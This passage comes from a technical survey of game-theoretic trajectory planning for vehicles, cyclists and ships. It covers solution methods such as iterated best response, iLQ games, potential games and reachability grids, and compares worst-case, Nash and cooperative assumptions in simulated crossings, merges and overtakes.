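subject to each agent's dynamics and limits, and to a minimum distance for every pair at every time step. In the cyclist model described earlier, an agent has four state variables and two controls. Five seconds in steps of a tenth of a second therefore require 300 numbers per agent. Ten agents need 3,000 numbers and, since they form 45 pairs, 2,250 distance constraints.

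Modern solvers routinely handle problems of this size, but computing time grows quickly with the number of agents. *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives cubic growth for one standard method, so doubling the number of agents multiplies the computing time by eight.

To avoid getting stuck on one order of passing, the mixed-integer program of Kessler and colleagues uses yes-or-no variables, which work as switches. For one direction, the constraint on cars i and j is

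p_i ≤ p_j − R + Mα,

where p_i and p_j are their positions along one axis, R is the required distance, and α is 0 or 1. If α is 0, car i must stay at least R behind car j along that axis. If α is 1, the very large number M makes the inequality true wherever the cars are, which switches the constraint off. There is one such inequality for each of four directions, and at most three of the four switches may be 1, so at least one constraint always applies.

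The program checks the front and rear of each car separately, which takes 16 switches per pair of cars per time step. A 20-step plan needs 320 switches for two cars and 3,200 for five. To avoid trying every setting, a solver first lets the switches take any value between 0 and 1. This problem is easier to solve and gives a lower bound on the objective value. The solver then fixes switches one after another and drops any group of settings whose lower bound is above the objective value of a plan it has already found.

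The resulting plan is optimal for a simplified model of the car. To keep the constraints linear, Kessler and colleagues surround each vehicle with boxes larger than the vehicle. In dense traffic, this can make a car brake hard in front of a narrow gap it could have driven through.

### Taking turns to respond

The simplest way to look for a Nash equilibrium in continuous motion is iterated best response, which Li and Vorobeychik used in their robot experiments. In the head-on meeting, if agent 1 first assumes that agent 2 will not swerve, its best response is 0.5. Agent 2 then responds with 0.25, agent 1 changes to 0.375, and agent 2 changes to 0.3125. Each response halves the distance to the equilibrium of 1/3, and the ninth is within a thousandth of it.

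Each response is an ordinary planning problem for one agent among moving obstacles, so existing software can solve it, even with hard constraints. But the procedure may never converge. In the overtaking game, the car behind switches to the free side, the car in front moves to block it, and the cycle repeats forever.

When the procedure does settle, the order of the turns can decide the outcome. Under the hard rule that the two swerves must add up to at least 1, agent 1 responds to a swerve of 0 with a swerve of 1. Agent 2's best response is then to stay at 0, and the procedure stops. Agent 1 does all the swerving only because it responded first. At the crossing, whichever car starts by assuming the other will go ends up yielding.

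### Games with an exact solution

One class of games needs no iteration. In a linear-quadratic game, the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic:

x(k+1) = F x(k) + G_1 u_1(k) + … + G_N u_N(k),

J_i = xᵀS_i x at the final step, plus the sum over earlier steps of xᵀQ_i x + u_iᵀR_i u_i.

The matrices F and G_i describe the motion, and S_i, Q_i and R_i set how much agent i minds each part of the state and its own effort. In the feedback equilibrium, each agent follows a rule u_i = −K_i x, and its cost from any step onwards is xᵀP_i x. The solver starts at the last step, where P_i equals S_i, and works backwards. If P_i⁺ is the matrix already found for the following step, the rules for the current step satisfy

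(R_i + G_iᵀP_i⁺G_i) K_i + G_iᵀP_i⁺ Σ_{j≠i} G_j K_j = G_iᵀP_i⁺F, for every i,

and the new cost matrix is

P_i = Q_i + K_iᵀR_i K_i + CᵀP_i⁺C, where C = F − Σ_j G_j K_j.

These are the coupled Riccati equations. They are coupled because each agent's K_i depends on all the others, so the solver has to find all the K_i together by solving one set of linear equations per time step.

A version of the head-on meeting with two chances to swerve shows how they work. The state s is the clearance still missing, which starts at 1, and each agent's cost is its two squared swerves plus the final s². At the second step, each agent swerves by s/3, which makes its remaining cost (2/9)s². At the first step, each therefore chooses its swerve u_i to minimise u_i² + (2/9)(1 − u_1 − u_2)², which gives 2/13, or 0.154. This reduces s to 0.692, so each agent then swerves by 0.231 and has a total cost of 0.130.

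With fixed schedules, each agent would swerve by 0.2 twice, at a cost of only 0.12. Under feedback rules, each agent swerves less at first because it knows the other will make up part of the shortfall.

Traffic rarely fits this class. A quadratic cost can penalise too little clearance on a chosen side, but it cannot represent that passing on either side is acceptable. The engineer must therefore choose the side, or the order of passing, before solving the game.

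### Repeating the exact solution

Iterative linear-quadratic (iLQ) games extend the method to realistic vehicles. David Fridovich-Keil and colleagues published the best-known version in 2020. The solver starts with a guess at every agent's trajectory, approximates the dynamics near those trajectories as linear and the cost functions as quadratic, and solves the resulting game exactly. It then moves the guess part of the way towards that solution and repeats the process until the trajectories stop changing.

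The basic method has no hard constraints, so engineers discourage collisions with large penalties. Its answer depends on the initial guess, and the trajectories can fail to converge. Huang and colleagues report that it took far longer than every other solver in their comparison, and that its plans were poor in the few cases it finished. But they tested it on an unusually large game that treated each possible intention of every other car as a separate player.

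### Solving everyone's conditions together

A third approach is to write down the conditions for each agent's plan to be optimal and solve them all together. In the head-on meeting, these were two linear equations. For vehicles, the equations are nonlinear, so the solver uses Newton's method, which approximates them by linear equations, solves those, and repeats from the new point. Each constraint adds an unknown called a multiplier, which sets how heavily breaking that constraint counts against a plan. Augmented-Lagrangian methods also add a penalty for violations and raise the multipliers after each round until the violations disappear. According to Huang and colleagues, one such solver, ALGAMES, is reportedly fast enough for real-time use with up to four players.

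These methods find a local equilibrium at best, because zero derivatives mean only that a small change of plan has no first-order effect. A plan with zero derivatives can still be worse than its neighbours, and the derivatives don't show whether passing on the left is better than passing on the right.

Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari (2026) compared this approach with iterated best response in *A Data-Driven Structural Decomposition of Dynamic Games via Best Response Maps*. They simulated two cars racing on a curved track from 1,200 different starting positions, with the cars at most 0.7 metres apart at the start. DGSQP, the solver for the combined conditions, solves a sequence of quadratic programs. All solvers ran on a single thread of an Intel Core i9 laptop processor.

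| Solver | Success | Median time | 95th percentile of time | Solutions that broke the safety distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGSQP | 62.0% | 0.70 s | 7.34 s | 0.8% |
| Iterated best response | 88.4% | 0.24 s | 0.84 s | 8.4% |
| Learned response | 70.0% | 0.84 s | 2.20 s | 7.1% |

The times and safety figures cover successful runs only. Iterated best response was faster than DGSQP and succeeded more often, but about one in twelve of its solutions violated the safety distance. Each plan covered only half a second of driving (ten steps of 0.05 seconds), and DGSQP typically took longer than that to compute one.

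Rabbani and colleagues proposed the learned response for cases where A doesn't know B's cost function. They trained a neural network on about 27,000 trajectories to predict B's best response to any plan of A's. The solver then requires A's plan to satisfy A's optimality conditions and B's plan to match the network's prediction.

The solver has to differentiate A's cost with B's plan held fixed before it inserts B's predicted response. If it inserted the response first, A would plan as a leader instead of a Nash player.

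### Potential games

In a potential game, minimising a single function gives a pure Nash equilibrium. Such a game has a function P that, whenever one agent alone changes its plan, changes by exactly as much as that agent's cost. At a minimum of P, no agent can lower its cost by changing only its own plan. Iterated best response also works reliably in these games, because every response that lowers an agent's cost also lowers P, so the procedure cannot cycle.

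The go-or-yield game is a potential game. Its potential P is 100 if both cars go, 1 if A goes first, 4 if B goes first and 6 if both yield, so P is lowest when A goes first. When A switches from yielding to going while B yields, for example, A's cost falls from 5 to 0 and P falls from 6 to 1. The overtaking game has no potential, because the cars can return to their starting choices through a series of switches that each benefit the car making the switch.

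For driving, Huang and colleagues give a sufficient condition. Each agent's cost must consist of a part that depends only on its own trajectory and a part for each other agent, and the two agents in a pair must assign the same cost to being close to each other. The potential is the sum of all the individual parts and each pair's shared part, counted once. Two cars that assign the same cost to a near miss satisfy this condition even if one puts more weight on arriving quickly. The condition generally fails in racing when a car gains by blocking its rival.

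*Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (Käfer, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) uses a different condition. In its motorway model, cars have no cost for being close and affect each other only through shared safety rules. The potential is then the sum of everyone's costs, so the joint-cost plan is a generalised Nash equilibrium, although the game has many others. In the head-on meeting with the hard rule, this plan is the equal split, in which each car swerves by 0.5. The result holds only if the rules bind both cars.

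Real road users may mind closeness unequally, as when a cyclist meets a truck. Hu and colleagues let λ_ij be the weight that vehicle i gives to its closeness to vehicle j, and use the average of λ_ij and λ_ji in the potential. Minimising it gives an approximate equilibrium, in which no vehicle can save more than

α ≤ T · K_max · max over i of Σ_{j≠i} |λ_ij − λ_ji|

by changing its plan alone. Here T is the planning horizon and K_max the largest possible closeness cost per second. If a cyclist's weight is 2 and a truck's is 1, with T = 10 and K_max = 1, then α is at most 10.

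They can often do better by first multiplying each vehicle's whole cost by a number p_i, which doesn't change its behaviour. Multiplying the truck's cost by 2 makes the two weights equal and reduces α to zero. With two vehicles that both give some weight to closeness, this always works. With three, it works only if

λ_12 λ_23 λ_31 = λ_21 λ_32 λ_13.

Three cars in a ring fail the test if each gives the next car twice as much weight as the previous one, because the weights multiply to 8 in one direction around the ring and 1 in the other. For such cases, Hu and colleagues search for the multipliers that minimize the bound on α.

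In a nine-vehicle simulation that narrowly failed the condition, one vehicle could have cut its cost by 65% by deviating from the plan found without multipliers. With multipliers, no vehicle could have cut its cost by as much as 4%. However, each vehicle's rule depended only on the time and its own state, so the vehicle could correct its own errors but could not react to unexpected behavior by another vehicle. This is a severe restriction among agents unfamiliar with one another.

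A potential also makes it easier to plan for unknown intentions. Huang and colleagues treat each possible intention as a separate player and weight each pair's closeness cost by the probability that both intentions are real. In one example, an ego car meets two cars with ten possible speeds each, which makes 21 players instead of 3. Cubic growth would multiply the computing time by 343, so they divide the problem among parallel processors that exchange results. Their convergence proof assumes convex costs and constraints, which planning problems for cars don't have, so it covers only the simplified problems that their solver constructs as it runs.

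### Filling a grid with worst cases

The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation from the previous section has no comparable shortcut for most vehicles. The usual solver covers the possible states with a grid and computes the guaranteed gap V at every point, working backwards in time:

V(x, t) = min{ ℓ(x), V(x, t + Δt) + Δt · H }.

Each update is simple. When accelerations and turning rates enter the dynamics linearly, the best and worst actions are always at the vehicles' limits, such as full braking, and the slope of V determines which limit applies. The number of points makes the computation difficult, though the car-following example needs only 125,000 at 50 per dimension, because a gap and two speeds describe it fully.

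Two steering cars have eight state variables, four each. Because a collision depends only on their relative position and heading, these and the two speeds are enough, which reduces the problem to five variables. With 50 grid points per dimension, the five-dimensional grid has 312 million points and takes up 1.25 gigabytes at 4 bytes per point. The eight-dimensional grid would have about 4 × 10^13 points and take up 156 terabytes. A computer that updated a billion points per second would need a third of a second per time step for five dimensions and 11 hours for eight. Three steering cars have nine variables, even in relative coordinates, and a grid in nine dimensions is far too large to compute.

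An engineer can do this calculation before the car is on the road. While driving, the car only looks up the value for its current state, which takes almost no time. With several neighbours, it can use the same two-car grid for each one and respond to the smallest value. This keeps the computation manageable, but the guarantee no longer covers cases where two neighbours together trap a car that could have escaped either one alone.

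### Recent solvers

Solvers published in 2025 and 2026 take different approaches to reducing the computation that Nash planning requires. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* avoids dependence on an initial guess by searching a network of drivable one-second motions. An outer search extends all the robots' trajectories together, starting with the plans that have the lowest global cost. An inner search then checks whether any robot has a lower-cost way to reach the same state in the same number of steps. If so, the solver discards the plan and all its continuations, because that robot could also lower the cost of any longer trajectory that begins this way.

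*Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* includes a proof that the result is the equilibrium with the lowest global cost on the network. But the inner search never compares waiting at a junction with driving through it when they end in different places. In the experiments, every step had the same cost, so plans of equal length differed only in their penalty for closeness, and the search could detect little else. The proof also seems to have a gap, because the solver keeps only the lowest-cost plan to each combination of states, while a higher-cost plan might be the only one whose continuation passes the inner test.

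IBR-GCS, the solver of Käfer and colleagues, applies iterated best response to motorway driving. For each lane and time step, it removes the stretches of road that other cars occupy and treats the remaining gaps as points in a network. A car's best response is the route through these gaps that minimizes its objective. Each gap is either on the route or not, but the solver relaxes this choice by allowing fractions, as mixed-integer solvers do. If the solution contains no fractions, it is an exact best response.

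Käfer and colleagues prove that if the error in every best response stays below some limit, no car can gain more than that limit in the long run by deviating. They acknowledge that this condition is hard to verify in advance, though the relaxation was very accurate in all their simulations. Their model also lets cars change lanes instantly between time steps, so the equilibrium applies only to a simplified version of the road.

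*SGTP* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives up proofs for speed. Its racing planner draws 128 random control sequences for each car, simulates them in parallel on a graphics processor, and discards those that leave the track or come too close to another car's predicted path. Each car takes the remaining trajectory with the lowest objective value as its response. After two rounds, the ego car responds once more and the computation stops, whether or not the plans have settled.

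| Solver | Agents in the test shown | Hardware | Time per plan | What it finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested search | 2 robots; 3 robots | laptop, Intel Core i9 | under 5 s; up to 526 s | equilibrium on the network, against deviations with the same end state |
| IBR-GCS | 6 cars | laptop, AMD Ryzen 7 | 297 s | approximate generalised equilibrium, exact if every best response is exact |
| α-potential games | 30 vehicles | not stated | not stated | approximate equilibrium with a known bound, if the solver reaches the global minimum |
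| SGTP | 3 cars | Nvidia RTX 4060 graphics processor | 0.095 s on average | approximate best responses, with no proof of equilibrium |

Of these, only SGTP has a reported time short enough for replanning about ten times a second. IBR-GCS needed five minutes to plan nine seconds of driving. The nested search's times exclude building the network, which took several hours for one scenario, although robots can reuse it. The search was much faster where robots had few options, taking only about 12 seconds for even the largest group at a simple crossroads.

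Li and colleagues also ran SGTP with up to ten cars on one track, where it stayed fast and had no collisions. With three cars, a version of iterated best response that solved a conventional optimisation problem for each car took 1.9 seconds on average, twenty times as long as SGTP. Some of that difference may come from the graphics processor. The planning horizon was only 1.2 seconds, which may be enough to race a small model car but is too short for a full-size car to stop from 20 m/s.

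## How the strategies behave in crossing, meeting and overtaking

Other road users see only the motion that results from a planner's assumptions, including how much room the vehicle leaves, whether it slows down and who goes first. Several research groups have compared the motion that different assumptions produce in the same encounter, mostly in simulation. Expecting the worst of the other agent hardly reduces the planner's performance in some of these encounters but reduces it greatly in others.

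### A cyclist with three kinds of opponent

The cycling model of Hoogendoorn and colleagues suits such a comparison because a modeller can change what a rider expects of the other and keep everything else the same. The rider controls her acceleration a and turning rate ω, and her position, speed v and direction φ follow from the four equations given at the start. At each decision time t_k, she picks the controls that minimise her predicted effort over the next T seconds,

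J = ∫ e^(−ηs) L ds + e^(−η(t_k + T)) Φ,

with the integral running from t_k to t_k + T. Φ is the terminal cost, and the discount rate η reduces the weight of costs that lie further ahead. The running cost L has five parts:

- accelerating or braking: a² / (2c_a)
- turning: ω² / (2c_ω)
- departing from the desired speed v⁰: (c_v/2)(v⁰ − v)²
- departing from the desired direction φ⁰: (c_φ/2)(φ⁰ − φ)²
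- being close to others: e^(−r/R⁰) · [ψ + (1 − ψ)(1 + cos θ)/2], added up over all other riders.

Here r is the distance to the other rider, R⁰ sets how quickly the discomfort fades with distance, and θ is the angle between the rider's direction and the line to the other rider. When ψ = 0, riders behind have zero weight and a rider alongside has half weight. When ψ = 1, all directions have equal weight.

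The best controls are a = −c_a λ_v and ω = −c_ω λ_φ. Here λ_v is how much the rider's remaining cost would rise if she were going slightly faster, and λ_φ is the same for her direction. If more speed would raise that cost, she brakes in proportion. The model fixes her position at the start of the horizon and the λ values at the end, so a computer has to work back and forth between them until the two are consistent.

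The rider predicts the other rider's behavior with a cost function like her own, in which only the closeness term depends on the kind of opponent. A cooperative opponent has the same closeness term as she does. A constant-velocity opponent gives closeness no weight, so he has no reason to leave his course. For a "demon" opponent, the model multiplies the closeness cost by −ζ, where ζ is a positive number that Hoogendoorn and colleagues set to 0.8. The demon seems to keep his other costs, which would make him milder than the opponent in a min-max plan, who would go to any effort to do harm.

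The head-on meeting with costs x_i² + (1 − x1 − x2)² shows what this change does. Suppose agent 1 believes that agent 2 minimises x2² − ζ(1 − x1 − x2)². For ζ below 1, agent 1's best swerve is then

x1 = 1 / (2 − ζ).

An agent with ζ = −1 expects a cooperative opponent and swerves by 1/3, which is the Nash equilibrium. With ζ = 0 it expects a constant-velocity opponent and swerves by 1/2, and with ζ = 0.8 it expects the demon and swerves by 5/6. If both agents use the same ζ, they pass with a clearance of 0.67, 1 or 1.67, respectively.

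### Meeting and overtaking

The three assumptions fall in the same order in the full model. In its head-on test, two riders who looked 5 seconds ahead passed about 0.7 apart sideways when each expected cooperation and more than 1 apart when each expected a demon. The result for the constant-velocity assumption fell in between. The riders who expected a demon first planned a very wide swerve and narrowed it as they drew closer, because an opponent with less time left can reach fewer places.

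The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size, because the reported distances don't match. The riders pass at 0.7, but a table in the paper gives a minimum distance of 1.08 in normalised units for what appears to be the same cooperative encounter. The two figures must use different scales or settings.

In the overtaking test, one rider was 25% faster than the other. With ψ = 0 and a cooperative opponent, the slower rider ignored the one behind and rode straight on while the faster one went round. When both expected a demon opponent, the slower rider swerved as well. She still gave no weight to a rider behind her, but a demon would come alongside, where he would have half weight, and might then cut in. Under the constant-velocity assumption she also swerved, but less. Hoogendoorn and colleagues report no distances or speeds for these two cases.

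The faster rider overtook only because the model included a slight preference for one side. Without it, she could not choose between left and right and stayed behind, at an average speed of 1.01 instead of 1.12. Equally good alternatives also keep two identical cars waiting for each other, though here only one rider gets stuck.

### Crossing at right angles

The paper gives both distances and speeds for the crossing test. Each speed below is a rider's average speed in her planned direction, as a fraction of the speed she wanted.

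| Assumed opponent | Rider 1 | Rider 2 | Mean of both | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.895 | 0.932 | 0.913 | 1.05 m |
| Constant velocity | 0.897 | 0.941 | 0.919 | 1.22 m |
| Demon (ζ = 0.8) | 0.941 | 0.912 | 0.926 | 1.44 m |

Expecting a demon increased the minimum distance by 37%, while the riders' average speed rose slightly, from 0.913 to 0.926. Rider 2 lost some speed, but rider 1 gained more, perhaps because they passed in a different order. The passing order in this model is partly accidental, since Hoogendoorn and colleagues trace it in the cooperative case to small numerical errors in their solver.

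Average speed does not reflect every disadvantage of caution. A wide swerve takes more turning and balancing, and the paper does not report the riders' total effort. It is fair to conclude that the cautious riders lost no time, but their ride may well have been less comfortable.

Other settings changed the distance between riders about as much as their assumptions about each other did. Two cooperative riders who looked 10 seconds ahead instead of 5 kept 1.20 metres apart, almost the same as riders who assumed constant velocity and looked 5 seconds ahead. Cooperative riders who put little weight on holding their direction kept 1.31 metres apart. An observer who measures only the gap between two cyclists therefore can't tell what they assume about each other. Cost weights can matter even more for cars. In *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026),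 raising two of them cut a Nash planner's collision rate in tightly timed simulated encounters from 43% to 12%.

Looking further ahead helped pairs of riders but hurt groups. When two groups met head-on, riders who looked 2.5 seconds ahead sorted themselves into six lanes and kept 98% of their desired speed on average. Riders who looked 10 seconds ahead kept 88%. In crossing groups, the same change reduced average speed from 92% to 51% of the desired speed. Hoogendoorn and colleagues explain that riders who look further ahead choose complicated paths that suit each of them individually and break up the orderly pattern. They did not test how the demon assumption affects groups.

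The model's parameters don't come from measured cyclists. Its riders have no width or length, and it can't represent a collision. It also has no case in which riders minimise a shared cost, and no separate Nash case. Its riders are "cooperative" only in the loose sense that they expect help, so the cooperative case is closer to a Nash game than to joint-cost planning.

The most important limit is that both riders always shared the same assumption. In the simplified meeting, an agent who expects cooperation swerves by 1/3. If the other agent is looking at a phone and goes straight, the clearance is only 1/3, compared with 5/6 if the first agent had expected a demon. This advantage of caution cannot show up in a test where both riders evade. Hoogendoorn and colleagues suggest, but do not test, combining assumptions to represent right of way. The rider with priority would assume that the other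 holds her course, and the rider who must yield would expect either cooperation or a demon.

### Merging when only speed can change

Caution was a much greater disadvantage in a simulated motorway merge. Qi, Aori and colleagues (2025), in *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving*, put an ego car on a one-lane ramp and another car on the lane it had to join. Both cars followed fixed paths, so the ego car could only speed up or slow down. It could merge in front of the other car or behind it.

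The simulated driver of the other car aimed for a constant speed until the ego car came within a set distance. From then on, the driver's average acceleration was

K(v_ego + θΔv − v_other),

plus random noise. A cautious driver has θ = −1 and aims to go slower than the ego car by Δv, which opens a gap. An aggressive driver has θ = +1 and aims to go faster than the ego car by the same amount. The ego car doesn't know in advance which kind it faces.

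Qi and colleagues compared five versions of model predictive control. The first, a min-max version, required the ego car to keep a safe distance even if the other car chose the most harmful accelerations possible. The second covered several possible futures, but all were variations on the other car's present acceleration and did not depend on what the ego car did. The third used the driver model above to predict the other car's reactions and treated both driving styles as equally likely.

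The last two designs also learned the driver's style. They started with a 50% belief in each style and updated it after every time step:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × likelihood of the observed acceleration under θ.

If a cautious driver is four times as likely as an aggressive one to brake the way the other car just did, the estimated probability that its driver is cautious rises from 50% to 80%. A second observation of the same strength raises it to 94%. One design, "explicit dual" control, added a reward for coming close to the other car while its driver's style was uncertain. The other, "implicit dual" control, included future updates of the estimate in its plan without such a reward, so it provoked a reaction only when the information seemed worth the effort.

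Each design drove 600 merges, half against cautious drivers and half against aggressive ones. The table also includes a controller that switches between designs.

| Design | Closest distance | Merged in front | Time to finish | Control effort | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 4.13 m | 1.0% | 5.85 s | 105.3 | 0.047 s |
| Several futures, no reactions | 1.99 m | 4.6% | 5.22 s | 54.1 | 0.324 s |
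| Several futures with reactions | 2.67 m | 24.6% | 4.93 s | 16.2 | 0.431 s |
| Explicit dual | 3.11 m | 47.3% | 4.62 s | 22.9 | 0.434 s |
| Implicit dual | 3.02 m | 43.0% | 4.65 s | 12.6 | 1.148 s |
| Switching | 3.24 m | 44.8% | 4.67 s | 14.5 | 0.313 s |

The min-max design kept the largest distance but almost never merged in front. It took only 1.2 seconds longer than the implicit dual design but used more than eight times as much control effort. Its strongest braking or acceleration averaged 3.39 m/s², compared with 0.93 m/s² for the implicit dual design, and its passengers would have had the roughest ride of all the designs.

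In this simulation, a driver starts to yield only when the ego car comes close. A planner that keeps its distance may therefore never detect that the other driver would have made room. In one merge, the implicit dual design accelerated briefly after 0.6 seconds, detected that the other car was yielding, and merged in front of it. The other designs had no way to determine whether the car would yield, so they merged behind it.

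All five designs avoided collisions in every run, so the extra distance kept by the min-max design made no measurable difference to safety. This is weak evidence of how safe the designs would be on a road, because the simulated drivers followed exactly the model that the last three designs used for their predictions. The runs included no drivers whose behaviour fell outside that model, and those are the drivers worst-case planning is meant to handle.

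The min-max design's guarantee also covered only 0.75 seconds, because it planned 15 steps of 0.05 seconds each. In one scenario the ego car aimed for 9 m/s, and a car at that speed needs 1.5 seconds to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s². A plan could therefore end in an inevitable collision state.

The min-max design did compute plans fastest. It took 0.047 seconds per plan and was the only design to finish within a single time step. The implicit dual design needed 1.148 seconds, or about 23 steps, on a fast laptop.

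### Switching between caution and probing

Qi and colleagues reduced this computing time by training a neural network to choose a design for each moment. The network takes both cars' positions and speeds and the current belief about the driver, and selects the min-max design, the design with reactions or the implicit dual design. They simulated more than 10,000 situations for training and labelled each with the simplest design that did nearly as well as the best. They penalised the network more for choosing too simple a design than for choosing one that was too advanced.

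The switching controller merged in front about as often as the implicit dual design, although it used that design in only 1.4% of time steps. It used the design with reactions in 42.3% of steps and the min-max design in 56.3%. In the merge described above, it switched first to the implicit dual design to test the other driver, then to the design with reactions, and finally to the min-max design as the cars converged.

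The design that performed worst when used alone was good enough for more than half of the driving. While the cars are far apart, or once one is clearly ahead, the other's worst possible action hardly changes the best plan. Worst-case planning hurts performance mainly in the brief period when either car could still go first.

At a simulated intersection without traffic lights, the ego car crossed first in 2.6% of runs under the min-max design, 23.9% under the design with reactions, 48.5% under the implicit dual design and 46.2% under the switching controller. These percentages don't measure quality directly, because one car has to go second and an ego car that always went first would be dangerous. The switching controller's high rate of merging in front on the ramp is also partly due to its training labels, which included a bonus for doing so.

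### Nash planners at a crossing

None of those five designs computes a Nash equilibrium. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* compares Nash and leader-follower control at a crossing, first in simulation and then with physical cars at one-tenth scale. Each car follows a straight path, and its controller picks an acceleration by predicting the result of holding it for 1.5 seconds. The cost is the sum of penalties for effort, closeness to the other car and departure from the desired speed. The interaction between the two cars is a potential game, and the Nash controller searches all pairs of accelerations for the one with the lowest potential.

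| Test on the physical cars | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Nash, equal positions | both yield and stay stopped |
| Nash, one car 1.0 m and the other 1.2 m from the crossing | one passes first |
| One leader, one follower | the leader passes first |
| Two leaders | collision |
| Two followers | both yield |

When the Nash cars started from equal positions, they ended up in the same standoff as two worst-case planners would, with both yielding. Both yielding is not an equilibrium in the go-or-yield example, but the search procedure may explain it. When two pairs of actions have the same potential, such as "I go, you yield" and "I yield, you go", the program keeps whichever it checks first. If both cars run the same program and check their own slower options first, each would choose the pair in which it yields. A difference of 20 centimetres in starting position was enough to break the tie.

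The two-leader test shows why simulation results need checking. In simulation, one leader yielded and the cars appeared to avoid a collision. On the physical cars, neither yielded and they crashed. The researchers blame errors in the cars' estimates of their own position and speed. However, even the simulated cars' centres came within 2.3 centimetres of each other. Any real vehicle is larger than that, so the simulation had probably produced a collision too but treated the cars as points.

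The controllers coped with a car that ignored them and drove on at constant speed. Both the Nash controller and the leader yielded to it, because avoiding the predicted collision outweighed everything else. When the other car approached quickly and then braked, the leader went ahead, while the Nash controller and the follower stayed stopped although the crossing was now clear. The slowest decision took 0.76 milliseconds, so computing time was not a problem.

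Different Nash planners can steer the ego car similarly while making different predictions about other road users. *Search-Based Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning Using Game Theory* (Panahandeh, Pirani and colleagues, 2025) tests three such planners on a left turn across the paths of a pedestrian and another car. In the example shown, all three steer the ego car to the right to avoid the pedestrian. Two predict that the other car will also move to its right, while the third predicts that it will move to its left. Relying on a wrong prediction could matter in a tighter space.

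Their own planner took 1.01 seconds on average for an encounter that lasts about 5 seconds, compared with 46 and 178 seconds for the other two. It is fast partly because the game covers only steering. A separate rule sets the ego car's speed, assuming that everyone else keeps a constant speed. The rule slows the car if it would reach the crossing point shortly after the nearest road user and speeds it up if it would arrive shortly before. Who goes first therefore depends mostly on a constant-speed forecast, although the planner's name refers to a Nash equilibrium.

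When a Nash planner determines who goes first, the engineer may be making that choice by weighting the agents' costs. In a crossing test in *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search*, robot 1 goes first and robot 2 waits whenever the weight on robot 1's cost is at least one half.

### Three cars and a 5% risk

A planner can also allow a small risk of collision instead of ruling it out. *Chance-constrained Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games for Multi-robot Interaction under Uncertainty* (Ren, Salizzoni and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to three cars arriving at a crossing from the top, left and right. Random disturbances push each car off its planned trajectory, and the plan must keep the total probability of breaking any safety rule over the next 10 seconds below 5%.

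The planner divides the 5% equally among all rules and time steps. For each pair of cars, it then requires

expected distance ≥ R + zσ,

measured along a chosen direction. R is the required distance, σ is the standard deviation of the cars' relative position, and z depends on the share of the risk. With three pairs of cars and 50 time steps, and leaving aside the rules on lanes and speed, each share is 0.033% and z is 3.4. To find an equilibrium, the solver gives each rule a multiplier and solves a linear-quadratic game each time it adjusts them.

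Ren and colleagues compared this game with a planner that controlled only the car from the top and treated the other two as moving obstacles. Over 100 simulated crossings, the game had a lower average total cost (105.4 against 125.4), and all three cars reached their goals in 4.8 seconds instead of 9.6. The top car went first in the game but waited for both of the others under the single-car planner.

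The game had a collision rate of 2% and the single-car planner had none. Both are within the 5% limit, and 100 runs are too few to tell them apart, since a planner with a true rate of up to about 3% could plausibly have no collisions in 100 runs. A risk of 2% per crossing would be intolerable in traffic, but an engineer can choose a smaller limit. If the disturbances follow a normal distribution, reducing the total risk a thousandfold, from 5% to 0.005%, raises z only from 3.4 to 5.0. However, no multiple of σ accounts for a driver who decides to run a red light, because that is not a small random disturbance.

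The comparison also favours the game because its planner controlled all three cars and had all their cost functions, so the cars from the left and right made room. In the single-car case, they kept to their planned trajectories. The saving of 4.8 seconds therefore comes from coordinating three cars as well as from predicting reactions, and it doesn't show how a Nash planner would perform among cars that it doesn't control and whose cost functions it doesn't have. Fifty trials with small robots produced no collisions, but they have the same limitation because one program computed every robot's strategy.

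Computing time also complicates the result. Solving the game took 3.61 seconds, but it was solved only once, before the cars set off, and the solution gave each car a rule it could apply instantly. The single-car planner took 1.33 seconds to compute each plan but needed a new one every 0.2 seconds, so on the study's laptop it was too slow to drive a real car.

### Why caution is cheap for a cyclist and expensive for a merging car

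The cautious cyclists lost no speed, while the cautious merging car almost always lost its place. Much of this difference arose because the cyclists could steer. A rider who moves d metres sideways over an approach of L metres lengthens her path by about d²/(2L). Over 20 metres, moving 1 metre sideways adds 2.5 centimetres and moving 1.4 metres adds 4.9, so the extra 40 centimetres of clearance add only 2.4 centimetres to her ride. A car on a fixed path can only create clearance by arriving earlier or later. If it needs to arrive 2 seconds later to be safe, it loses those 2 seconds and also has to brake and speed up again.

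Ships can steer freely, but caution can still take them far off their route because they need much larger distances and often meet several others at once. Lisowski (2013), in *Optimal and game control algorithms of a ship in collision situations*, simulated a ship that had to pass nine others at a distance of at least one nautical mile. It ended up 5.19 nautical miles off its planned route when it prepared for the others to hinder it, 3.15 when it expected them to cooperate and 1.08 when it assumed they would hold their course and speed.

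The middle figure is odd because a cooperative ship could hold its course, so expecting cooperation should never lead to a longer detour than expecting no change. Perhaps the model did not allow the cooperative ships to hold their course, or its step-by-step method missed the best overall route. *Review of Ship Collision Avoidance Guidance Algorithms Using Remote Sensing* (2022) reports the same order for a ship passing 15 others, with deviations of 6.1, 3.8 and about 2.2 nautical miles, though the first two figures come from different types of game. Both studies clearly show that preparing for hindrance lengthens the detour, but neither is good evidence about the benefit of expecting cooperation.

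Caution can also cause a long delay when it determines who passes first. In the head-on meeting, a more cautious cyclist passes further to the side but no later. At a crossing or merge, a slightly more cautious car may go second instead of first, and its delay then jumps from zero to several seconds.

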